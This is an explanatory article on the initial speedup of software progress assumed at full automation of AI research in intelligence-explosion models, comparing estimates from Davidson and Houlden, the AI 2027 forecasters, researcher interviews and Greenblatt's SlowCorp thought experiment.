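# The initial research speedup assumed at full automation in models of a software intelligence explosion

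## What these models assume on the day AI research is automated

A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Several economic models of such a period begin on the day AI can do all of the research at an AI company. On that day, software progress jumps to a multiple of its earlier pace, because the AI researchers far outnumber the people they replace and think faster. This multiple is called the initial speedup, or f. Better AI begins to speed up the research that produces it only after this jump. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a median of 8 for f and a range from 2 to 32, relative to the pace of 2020 to 2024.

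No company has announced that it has fully automated AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems at Anthropic completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They expect much more automation over the next few years and consider full automation in that time a serious possibility.

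### Compute, software and the loop between them

AI improves when developers use more computing power (compute) or better software. In this literature, "software" covers everything besides compute that makes AI better: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and the scaffolding of tools and prompts around a model. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describe the language model GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2. They count prompting a model to think step by step as software, since it needs no new chips.

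*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) combines progress in compute and software into one measure, effective compute. This is physical compute times the efficiency of the software that uses it, so one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. The effective compute behind AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year. Davidson and Houlden treat a tenfold rise as one year of AI progress and credit half of it to software and half to compute. If compute stops growing, a software speedup (f) of 2 only keeps overall AI progress at its recent pace, and a speedup of 8 makes it four times as fast.

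Better software does little to enlarge the research workforce while people do the research, but once AI does it, every improvement adds to the workforce, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI, or faster and more capable ones. Those copies then look for the next improvement. AI could also design better chips, and robots could build more of them. But new chip factories take years to build, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, while a new frontier model takes about three months to train. Modellers therefore hold compute constant to see what software could do alone. Davidson and Houlden call this conservative, because compute would probably keep growing. They also assume that nobody pauses the research to check its safety or to understand it, which makes the modelled progress faster, and that each doubling of effective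 compute keeps adding as much capability as it has in recent years.

The AI workforce could be very large, because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. It also assumes that an AI of expert ability needs no more compute to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that it could need much more. If the first such systems need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

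Davidson and Houlden avoid this uncertainty by defining full automation as the point at which AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much research labour as before. They call AI of this kind ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". They considered definitions ranging from a tenfold to a 100,000-fold increase in labour and chose one in between. The speedup of 8 therefore applies to a 900-fold increase, and a different definition would need a different speedup.

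Davidson and Houlden also measure software by counting copies. Software doubles when the same compute can run twice as many parallel copies of the AI, or when some other improvement helps research as much as that would. An AI that becomes smarter without needing less compute therefore counts as more copies. They admit that this conversion is speculative. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a model that tracks only efficiency describes a "labour explosion" and does not model the growth of intelligence itself.

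### The law of motion

The equations come from a model of how ideas accumulate that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Davidson and Houlden adapt it as follows:

- Software progress: dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)
- Research input: R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)
- Research labour: L = d × S

S is the level of software, L is the labour used to improve it, and C is the compute available for experiments, which stays constant. R is the research input that labour and experiments produce together. The constants a, b, c and d set the scale, and the Greek letters are the remaining parameters.

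The labour exponent, α, is the weight given to thinking relative to experiments. Davidson and Houlden's middle value is 0.5, which means that doubling labour with compute fixed raises research input by 41%. In this formula, adding labour always raises research input, even if each researcher can run very few experiments, but each addition raises it by less than the one before.

The duplication penalty, λ, is below 1 because people or AIs working at the same time repeat one another's work, and some steps have to wait for others. At the assumed value of 0.6, doubling the research input makes software progress 52% faster. Multiplying λ by α gives the parallel-labour exponent, p, which is 0.3 here. Doubling the number of researchers on the same compute therefore speeds up progress by only 23%.

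Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and the exponent β measures how strongly this slows progress. If labour stayed the same, each doubling of software would divide its growth rate by 2^β.

In the third equation, labour grows in proportion to software, so a doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^p, through the extra labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the next improvements are harder. Progress accelerates if p is larger than β. Davidson and Houlden express this comparison as the ratio r = λα/β, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. They prefer this form because researchers can estimate r by comparing the past growth of software with the growth of the effort that went into it. If r is above 1, each doubling of software supplies more labour than the next doubling needs, and progress speeds up. If r is exactly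 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below 1, it slows.

Full automation therefore does not guarantee an explosion. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites that passage as an example of treating automation as sufficient, when diminishing returns or bottlenecks could still prevent an explosion.

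If r stayed above 1, the software level would become infinite in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by assuming an effective limit, a level beyond which software cannot improve on given hardware. For example, no program could make a basic calculator perform like a human expert. In their model, r falls by a constant amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting level. They acknowledge that returns might instead stay high until software is much closer to the limit, or collapse when it is still far away.

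### Why the model needs a starting speed

From these equations follows a rule for how long software takes to double:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The rule determines the ratio between successive doubling times. It doesn't determine the first doubling time, because that depends on the constants a, b, c and d, which cancel out of the ratio.

A toy model by Eth and Davidson helps show the difference between r and the initial speed of research. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the one after that 4.5, and so on, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1. Each takes 75% as long as the last, and the infinite series adds up to 8 months. (If the number of papers triples each time instead, the doublings last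 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.) If every AI researcher in the first case writes eight papers a month, the ratio is still 75% and r is unchanged, but the whole series takes one month.

Davidson and Houlden calculate how long the first doubling of software takes after full automation by dividing its recent doubling time, which they take to be 3 months, by the initial speedup, f. The first doubling takes about 11 days if f is 8, compared with about 46 days if f is 2 and about 3 days if f is 32.

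The 3-month baseline is adjusted from an estimate by the research group Epoch that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months, so that reaching a given level of capability takes half as much training compute. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to 6 months to include improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to 3 months because better training also produces more capable models, which they value more than an equal gain in the number of copies. With f = 8, the 6-month figure would give an initial doubling time of 23 days.

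The initial jump matters more when the feedback is weak, as it is at Davidson and Houlden's median values. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before. Even if r never fell, software would have to double 20 times for the feedback to double the pace of progress, while the jump raises that pace eightfold on the first day.

Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, ran a similar calculation without any jump. They left out limits on compute and took their exponents from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, their estimate of the current doubling time. Each later doubling took 76% as long as the last, a much steeper acceleration than Davidson and Houlden's, and software progress reached ten times its present pace after about 17 months. With an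 f of 8, the first doubling takes 17 days, and by the end of it software is already advancing more than ten times as fast as today.

### How the starting speed entered the models

In Davidson's 2023 model, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of AI takeoff, the speedup built up as AI took over research bit by bit, with no jump at full automation. Davidson asked how long AI would need to get from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. His best guess was that AI able to automate all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to automate 20%. Chip spending, chip quality and software all grew in the model. In his best-guess scenario, help from AI cut the time between the 20% and 100% levels from about 12 years to about 5, and the median across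 his simulations was about 3. What happened after full automation was a side issue, but he guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year because AI would by then multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson assumed fixed hardware and complete automation, and focused on whether r was above 1, which they judged likely. They said little about the starting pace. Software efficiency was doubling roughly every 6 months, and they supposed, "as a ballpark figure", that the extra labour might cut this to a month or two, which implies an f between 3 and 6. Five months later, Davidson and Houlden made the starting pace a parameter with its own probability distribution. They also added the effective limit, so that they could estimate how much progress would occur in a year as well as whether it would accelerate.

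Researchers have since taken four approaches to this number. Davidson and Houlden defend a value of about 8, based on a cautious reading of several surveys and calculations. Others put it at 20 or more, including the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, who interviewed AI researchers and arrived at 21 for the same 30 copies at 30 times human speed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) give a basis for thinking that the need for experiments caps the speedup. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, research input has a limit that adding AI researchers can't raise. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) derives the conditions for an explosion from how fast AI is taking over research tasks, which people can observe now, without assuming a day of full automation.

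## The case for a starting speedup of about eight

Davidson and Houlden use a median speedup of 8, which is lower than most of the estimates they based it on. Interviews, a survey and a simple formula gave them figures between 10 and 28 for the effect of 900 times as much research labour.

### Why 900 times the labour

"Full automation" doesn't specify how much labour AI adds. Replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI would fully automate the research but barely speed up software progress. Replacing each with a million much better AIs would also be full automation, and might speed up progress enormously.

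Davidson and Houlden think it matters most to choose one definition and keep to it, but they also explain why they avoided very weak and very strong ones. With a weak definition, such as ten times the labour, the model would start early and the explosion would take several years to gather speed. Companies would keep adding chips during those years, but the model holds compute fixed, so its forecast would be much too slow. With a strong definition, such as 100,000 times the labour, the company could only have met it by improving its software a great deal in a short time, so much of the explosion would be over before the model began.

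They also sketch a company with enough chips for such a workforce. It trains its AI with 10^28 operations and runs it on hardware that performs 10^21 operations a second. They estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company can run the equivalent of a million researchers, or 1,000 for each of its 1,000 human employees. That is close to the 900 in the definition. A million is only a twentieth of the workforce that Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI's compute, but an AI that needed ten times as much computation as a brain would leave only 100 per employee. The supply of chips therefore makes 900 plausible, along with many other numbers.

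The 30 copies match the average ability of the people they replace, not that of the company's best researchers. Real AI will be better than people at some parts of research and worse at others. Davidson and Houlden therefore also count AI that speeds up progress as much as 30 copies of each researcher working at 30 times human speed would.

### From 900 to 15

One of their estimates comes from a formula based on their growth model. It uses their middle values for the labour exponent (α = 0.5), which weighs thinking against experiments, and for the duplication penalty (λ = 0.6), which reduces the value of working in parallel. They calculate the effect of the extra copies and the effect of the extra speed separately, then multiply:

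- Thirty times as many researchers: 30^(α × λ) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8
- Thirty times the thinking speed: 30^α = 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5
- Both together: 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

(The web version of the paper misprints the exponent for the extra copies as α to the power of λ. That would give about 9.4 instead of 2.8.)

Both effects are far smaller than 30 because the researchers have no more compute for experiments than before. The copies add less than the speed because the duplication penalty applies only to copies. A single researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can finish each step before starting the next.

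The result therefore depends on how the 900 divides into copies and speed. Davidson and Houlden do not calculate the two extremes, but their formula implies a speedup of 900^0.3, or 7.7, if all the extra labour came as copies working at human speed, since the penalty would then apply to all of it. Replacing each researcher with one AI that thought 900 times as fast would avoid the penalty and give a speedup of 900^0.5, or 30. Their even split gives 15.

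The equations that drive the rest of the simulation also give 7.7. They apply λ to the whole research input, whether the labour comes from more copies or faster ones, so multiplying labour by 900 speeds up progress 7.7 times. Davidson and Houlden describe the formula behind the 15 as the same model, although it applies λ only to the number of copies. The two can be reconciled, because the simulation counts labour in equally useful parallel copies. Under the formula, thinking 30 times as fast is worth as much as having about 290 copies. Each human researcher would then be replaced by the equivalent of 8,700 parallel copies, and 8,700^0.3 is again 15. But full automation would then increase labour by much more than a factor of 900.

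Neither exponent has much evidence behind it. Davidson and Houlden simply assume the labour exponent, α, and know of no good evidence on the duplication penalty. The estimated speedup is especially sensitive to α. Lowering α to 0.4 gives a speedup of 9, and raising it to 0.6 gives 26. The duplication penalty would have to move from 0.6 to about 0.3 or 0.9 to make as much difference.

Under the same formula, the speedup depends heavily on how full automation is defined. If the extra labour always divides evenly between copies and speed, ten times the labour gives a speedup of 2.5, and 100,000 times the labour gives 100. All of these figures would be too high if experiments put a hard cap on progress, as Whitfill and Wu suggest they might.

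### What five AI researchers expected

Davidson and Houlden took two more estimates from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Davidson co-wrote the interview study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviews took place in March 2024, when AI could do only a small part of this work, so the interviewees had to imagine full automation without having seen anything close to it.

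The interviewers described the same 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden later used as their definition. Each researcher chose a large past project of their own that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone. They then estimated how quickly leading companies would make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years, though two answered for other periods. Finally, they considered four possible gains one at a time: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments wherever possible, and better allocation of staff and chips.

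The table gives their answers as multiples of normal speed. The years in brackets are the amount of normal progress the researcher had in mind.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 (3 years), 2 to 2.5 (10 years), 3 (30 years) | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 (5 years) | 1.5 to 2 | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs | About the same as fixing bugs |
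| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | 20 (60 years) | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 (3 years), 2.5 to 3.3 (10 years) | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | Very large | Very little |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 (3 years), 5 to 10 (10 years) | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

Forethought summarises the answers on overall progress as a range of 2 to 20. Davidson and Houlden report a geometric mean of 5. A geometric mean multiplies the answers and takes a root, so one very high answer raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. The raw answers give about 5 whether one uses each person's answer for the shortest period or for the period closest to ten years. The group is so small that one person can still move the mean, which would be about 3.5 without Researcher 3.

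Most of the five researchers thought the time experiments take to run would be the main limit. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more thinking would not help enormously. The researchers expected AI to learn more from the same chips but disagreed about how much more. One thought good researchers already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better choices could help a great deal.

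The researchers also disagreed about small experiments. These need little compute, and the time people take to write the code often limits how many get run, so fast AI programmers could run many more. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher's example was training on human ratings of a model's answers, which works for GPT-3 but might not improve GPT-2. Fine-tuning needs little compute, and one researcher thought that a shortage of talent limits it more than a shortage of chips. Another warned that a larger workforce might slow itself down because engineers would have to review each other's code, which is one of the effects that the duplication penalty represents.

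Interviewees disagreed about whether the speedup would grow or shrink over time. Researcher 4 expected a speedup of 10 for the next three years' worth of progress but only about 3 for the next ten, while Researcher 5 expected the speedup to grow. One interviewee thought returns would diminish once AI had found the easy improvements. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within 3 to 10 years, and thought abundant AI labour would bring it much sooner. Since f measures the pace just after full automation, the answers for three years match it most closely.

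### Turning the interview answers into software speedups

Davidson and Houlden also combined the answers about separate gains and got a geometric mean of 14. This figure is much less reliable than the 5. Researcher 1's four gains multiply to 1.9 and Researcher 5's to about 1.5, but Researcher 3's multiply to at least 400, twenty times that person's own estimate for overall progress. Researchers 2 and 4 described some of the gains only in words, and Davidson and Houlden do not explain how they converted these to numbers. Forethought points out that most of the separate gains apply only to the experimental part of a project. Doubling the speed of experiments does not double the speed of the whole project, so multiplying the gains overstates their combined effect.

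The 5 and the 14 are speedups in overall AI progress, while f is the speedup in software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of recent progress to software, so a company that made five years of overall progress in one year through software alone would need ten years' worth of software progress. A speedup of 5 in overall progress therefore corresponds to 10 for software, and 14 corresponds to 28.

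The interviewers, however, had told the researchers that compute would keep growing at its recent rate. New chips would then still supply their usual half a year of progress each year, and software would need to supply only the other 4.5 years, which is 9 times its normal contribution instead of 10. By the same reasoning, the 28 becomes 27. The difference is small at the start, but more chips also allow more and larger experiments over time, so the answers for ten years or more may be too high for a model that holds compute fixed.

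The scenario also gave the AI copies their own compute in addition to the company's normal supply, so running them took no compute away from experiments. A company with a fixed stock of chips might have to divide it between the two. If the copies took half of the chips used for experiments, the formula's speedup of 15 would fall to about 11. If they took 5%, it would hardly change. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the research supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, assumes that a similar workforce would need only 5% of a company's compute.

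A company could also divert chips from serving its customers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) offers some support for this, based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. In ten of the interviews, limited compute came up as a reason for companies to keep such AI for their own research. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. If companies think this way, they may have enough chips to run the copies without cutting back on experiments.

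Field and colleagues do not provide another estimate of f, the speedup at full automation. They defined automation more loosely, to include any AI that contributes meaningfully to developing leading models. The only speedups they report are for tools that help human researchers. One participant imagined an assistant that makes coding five times as fast, and another suggested that a tenfold boost to researchers would be a sign that automation was near.

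Their interviews help show how representative the earlier five researchers were. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the 25 interviews and data in 5, which fits what the five had said. Participants expressed doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews, and academics were more sceptical than people at leading AI companies. All five had worked at such companies, and the interviewers had found them through their own professional networks. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. A group that included academics might well have given lower numbers, although company researchers probably know more about how much a shortage of compute slows their work.

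Fifteen of the 25 also distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. Davidson and Houlden's definition requires AI to do both as well as an average researcher. A company whose AI writes excellent code but chooses poor experiments has not reached their starting point, and its speedup could be much smaller.

### How the estimates became a range of 2 to 32

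Davidson and Houlden compared the interview results and the formula with several figures from *AI 2027*. They also considered a thought experiment about a company with fewer and slower researchers, which suggested a large speedup but gave no number.

| Method | AI it describes | Speedup of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Five interviews, overall estimate | 30 copies at 30 times speed | 10 |
| Five interviews, separate gains combined | 30 copies at 30 times speed | 28 |
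| *AI 2027* survey about working with less compute | 30 copies at 30 times speed | 21 |
| Growth formula | 30 copies at 30 times speed | 15 |
| *AI 2027* analysis of separate gains | AI as good as the best coders, perhaps weaker at research | 5 |
| *AI 2027* analysis of separate gains | AI as good as the best researchers | 417 |
| Company with fewer and slower researchers | The reverse of 30 copies at 30 times speed | Large, no number |

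The four figures for 30 copies at 30 times speed have a geometric mean of about 17, twice the median that Davidson and Houlden chose. They are not independent, since the 10 and the 28 come from the same five people. The 5 and the 417 describe different kinds of AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves combined several methods and settled on 25 for AI as good as the best researchers.

Davidson and Houlden give one reason for a lower estimate: weaker AI will have made many of the easier improvements before full automation. They do not calculate how much lower the estimate should be. In their formula, if ideas get harder to find at their middle rate (β = 0.25) and the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same, a little under four doublings of software would reduce a speedup of 15 to 8. At the recent pace of one doubling every three months, that would take less than a year.

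The range of 2 to 32 is log-uniform, so each doubling within it is equally likely. The speedup f has a 25% chance of falling in each of the ranges 2–4, 4–8, 8–16 and 16–32. It has a 27% chance of being higher than the formula's 15 and a 15% chance of being lower than 3. The distribution gives no probability to values outside the range, which excludes the most optimistic interviewee's estimate, an overall speedup of 20 that becomes 40 for software. It also excludes the possibility that a shortage of experiments keeps the speedup below 2.

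### Whether the evidence is too thin for a forecast

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that it looked far more rigorous than its evidence justified. The reader complained that half of the inputs to the speedup estimate came from asking five company employees to guess, and saw no justification for the estimate of how much parallel labour helps. The reader also argued that few people would study the paper closely, and that the rest would take its equations and simulations as a sign of strong evidence for the forecast. The complaint about the interviews is fair, since two of the four figures for 30 copies at 30 times speed come from those five people.

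Davidson replied that the model takes only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. Writing down the equations lets readers see what follows from each assumption and try their own numbers. Davidson thought that leaving out the simulation would have made the forecast worse and hidden the reasoning, and that the paper contained at least as much evidence as earlier forecasts of this kind, including the one behind *AI 2027*.

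Davidson accepted part of the criticism. The evidence on such questions is weak, and people outside the field can easily overestimate its strength. Davidson removed a claim to show "exactly" how big the explosion would be and added a warning near the start of the paper that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly affect the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a similar warning to their own forecast in December 2025.

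Much of the argument concerned the effective limit on software, where Davidson agreed that the real uncertainty is wider than the simulated range. For the initial speedup, the objection weakens the case for the median more than the case for the range. If experiments do not impose a hard cap, modest evidence is enough to support the view that 900 times as much research labour would make software progress between 2 and about 30 times as fast. The same evidence gives little reason to prefer a speedup of 8 to one of 5 or 15. The first doubling of software after full automation would take 11 days at a speedup of 8, 18 days at 5, and 6 days at 15.

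## The case for a starting speedup of twenty or more

At a speedup of 20, software would double for the first time less than five days after full automation. Two arguments support a jump of this size. In the first, from April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much more a large, fast AI workforce could learn from a fixed stock of chips. The second comes mostly from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who asked how much an AI company would lose if it had fewer and slower staff, and inferred what it would gain from the opposite change.

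### The superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a company automates coding in March 2027 and by December builds superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. To explain how progress could be that fast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to get from one level of AI to the next without AI's help or more chips. They then divided that time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves with AI's help than with people alone.

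Two of their levels lie close to full automation:

- A superhuman coder finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, on 5% of its compute. People still direct the research. The multiplier is 5.
- A superhuman AI researcher is just as fast and numerous, but matches the best human researcher at the whole job, including deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean. The multiplier is 25.

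They expected the company to own the equivalent of 10 million H100s (an Nvidia chip for AI) in 2027. They estimated that 5% of these could run 50,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as the best human. They thought people alone would need about four years to get from the AI coder to the AI researcher, unless the first coder was already good enough at research. In their simulation, the median time was less than four months, because the multiplier rose from 5 to 25 along the way.

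Neither multiplier directly estimates f. Davidson and Houlden consider copies of only average ability, and they expect AI that matches the best researcher to be worth much more than 30 average researchers. They think the superhuman coder is closer to their own definition.

The baselines also differ. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier compares AI with people working at the same date, when the easy improvements have already been made, while f compares it with the pace of 2020 to 2024. Lifland said on episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, that the *AI 2027* forecast of when AI would automate coding had wrongly ignored this difference, which made progress look too fast. The adjustment that lowers the growth formula's 15 to 8 would lower a multiplier of 25 to about 13.

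### Adding up separate gains

To estimate the coder's multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that writing code would become about 100 times as fast. Researchers would then spend most of their time waiting for experiments, discussing the results and choosing what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how far abundant coding labour could ease these limits, and later guessed how much superhuman researchers would add.

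| Source of the gain | Superhuman coder | Further gain from superhuman researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Fewer bugs and less wasted compute | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Better choice of experiments, from having more researchers | None | 2 to 8 |
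| Better choice of experiments, from having abler researchers | None | 1.5 to 5 |
| All gains multiplied | 5.8 | 417, including the coder's gain |

Faster coding would let a research team gain more from extra chips. A company might now give its most important team a fifth of its chips. If it gave that team all of them, the team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote the next piece of code. If writing the code took almost no time, the team could use all the chips to work about five times as fast.

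Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded the 5.8 down to 5. They set the 417 aside because it "feels too high", and they admit that this also casts some doubt on the 5, which they reached in the same way. Multiplying the gains treats them as independent, but a company that has already shrunk an experiment saves less by stopping it early. The 417 also falls to about 38 without the two rows for better choice of experiments.

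### From a poll about compute to a speedup of 21

The figure of 21 starts from an informal Slack poll of AI safety researchers about how fast their research would go with a tenth of the compute. The poll produced six estimates, two of them from one person who answered separately for theory and experiments. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 times the present speed, with a median of 0.6.

This is the 40% slowdown that Davidson and Houlden report, but Kokotajlo and Lifland did not use it unchanged. They thought that researchers at leading AI companies depend more on compute than the people in the poll, so they lowered the 0.6 to 0.4, which is a slowdown of 60%. They then reasoned as follows:

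1. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own time.
2. If a tenfold cut in compute leaves 40% of the speed, a thirtyfold cut leaves about 22%.
3. Working 30 times as fast at 22% efficiency makes progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22 ≈ 7).
4. Having 30 copies of each researcher makes it about 3 times faster again, which gives 7 × 3 = 21.

The factor of 3 is a guess, with a range from 1.5 to 6. The extra copies could watch every experiment as it runs, plan and analyse each one more carefully, and pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory.

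The 22% is slightly wrong. The formula in their footnote, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), gives 26%, which would raise the final figure from 21 to 23. Their decision to lower the poll's answer matters much more, since the original 0.6 would have given a speedup of 42. Lifland also wanted to raise the 7 to 10 because AI doesn't sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to keep the 7. Using 10 would have made the final figure 30.

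This calculation is closely related to Davidson and Houlden's growth formula. Keeping 40% of the speed with a tenth of the compute corresponds to a labour exponent (α) of 0.6, compared with their 0.5. The factor of 3 for extra copies is close to their 2.8. Most of the difference between 21 and 15 therefore comes from different assumptions about how much a shortage of compute would slow research. The estimate of 21 is based on a handful of replies and a correction made by judgement.

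Another answer from the same poll suggests the extrapolation may be too high. Respondents thought that ten times as much compute would speed up their work by only 18%, much less than they expected to lose from a tenfold cut. If compute matters more as it gets scarcer, a thirtyfold cut would leave less than 26% of the speed.

The 21-fold speedup applies to copies of a company's existing staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted it for superhuman researchers by multiplying by 2.5 for higher ability and by roughly a half for the loss of diversity among near-identical copies, which gave 26. The 2.5 comes from eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people instead of its median ones, and their median answer was 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root because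 companies already employ some of those best people.

They also multiplied the software speedup of 10 from Forethought's five interviews by the same 2.5, which gave 24 after simulation. This was close to the earlier 26, and they settled on 25. But both results rely on the same eight friends for the effect of ability, and only the 26 includes a deduction for lost diversity. The same deduction would cut the 24 to about 12.

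### Better choices with the same chips

A common objection to such large multipliers is that the parts of research that AI can't speed up will limit the overall pace. If people spend a tenth of their time on a task that AI can't do any faster, the argument goes, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that research isn't a fixed list of tasks. An AI that carried out experiments no faster than people would still make progress five times as fast if each experiment it chose were five times as informative. They call skill at choosing and interpreting experiments "research taste", and they think AI could have much better taste than people. Their eight friends thought that taste alone would make a company staffed entirely by its best people 3.25 times as productive as one staffed by median people.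 AI companies also pay their best researchers very well. Since ability varies so much among people and shows no sign of levelling off at the top, Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt that the best human researchers are near the limit.

This is a good answer to the claim that a fixed share of slow tasks caps the speedup. It gives less support to any particular number, because the estimates of taste are people's opinions of their colleagues, and no one has measured how much an AI with better taste learns from the same experiments.

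In December 2025 the forecasters replaced these estimates with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which treats coding and research taste separately. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that, in the new model, unlimited coding labour might make software progress about 15 times as fast, even with today's research taste and no extra compute. Lifland expects the fastest explosions to come mostly from better taste, because a shortage of experiments limits the value of more code sooner than the value of better choices.

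### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Few people have any feel for what 200,000 tireless experts could do with a company's chips. It may be easier to imagine a company with too few researchers and too little time. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use this to estimate the speedup, by comparing three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
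|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | All at the median of a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

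NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation. Its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. AutomatedCorp has the same total compute as NormalCorp, so its researchers have a fiftieth as much for each year of thinking.

SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and none of its best people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would make progress at least 10 times as fast as SlowCorp. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is similar in time and ability and larger in staff, so Greenblatt concludes that AutomatedCorp should make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20.

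Greenblatt and Lifland treat a 5-fold increase in staff in one step as about as useful as a 50-fold increase in the other, because large teams duplicate more of each other's work. This amounts to an exponent of 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger one, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3.

To explain why the two steps should be similar, they imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people, whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, and who have as much compute as we do. The aliens would be wrong to conclude that limited compute would keep faster and better researchers from helping much, because human companies make much faster progress with the same compute. We may be in the same position relative to faster minds. Someone who expects SlowCorp's handicaps to slow progress a lot but automation to speed it up only a little therefore needs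 to explain why the benefits of extra labour should run out at about the human level.

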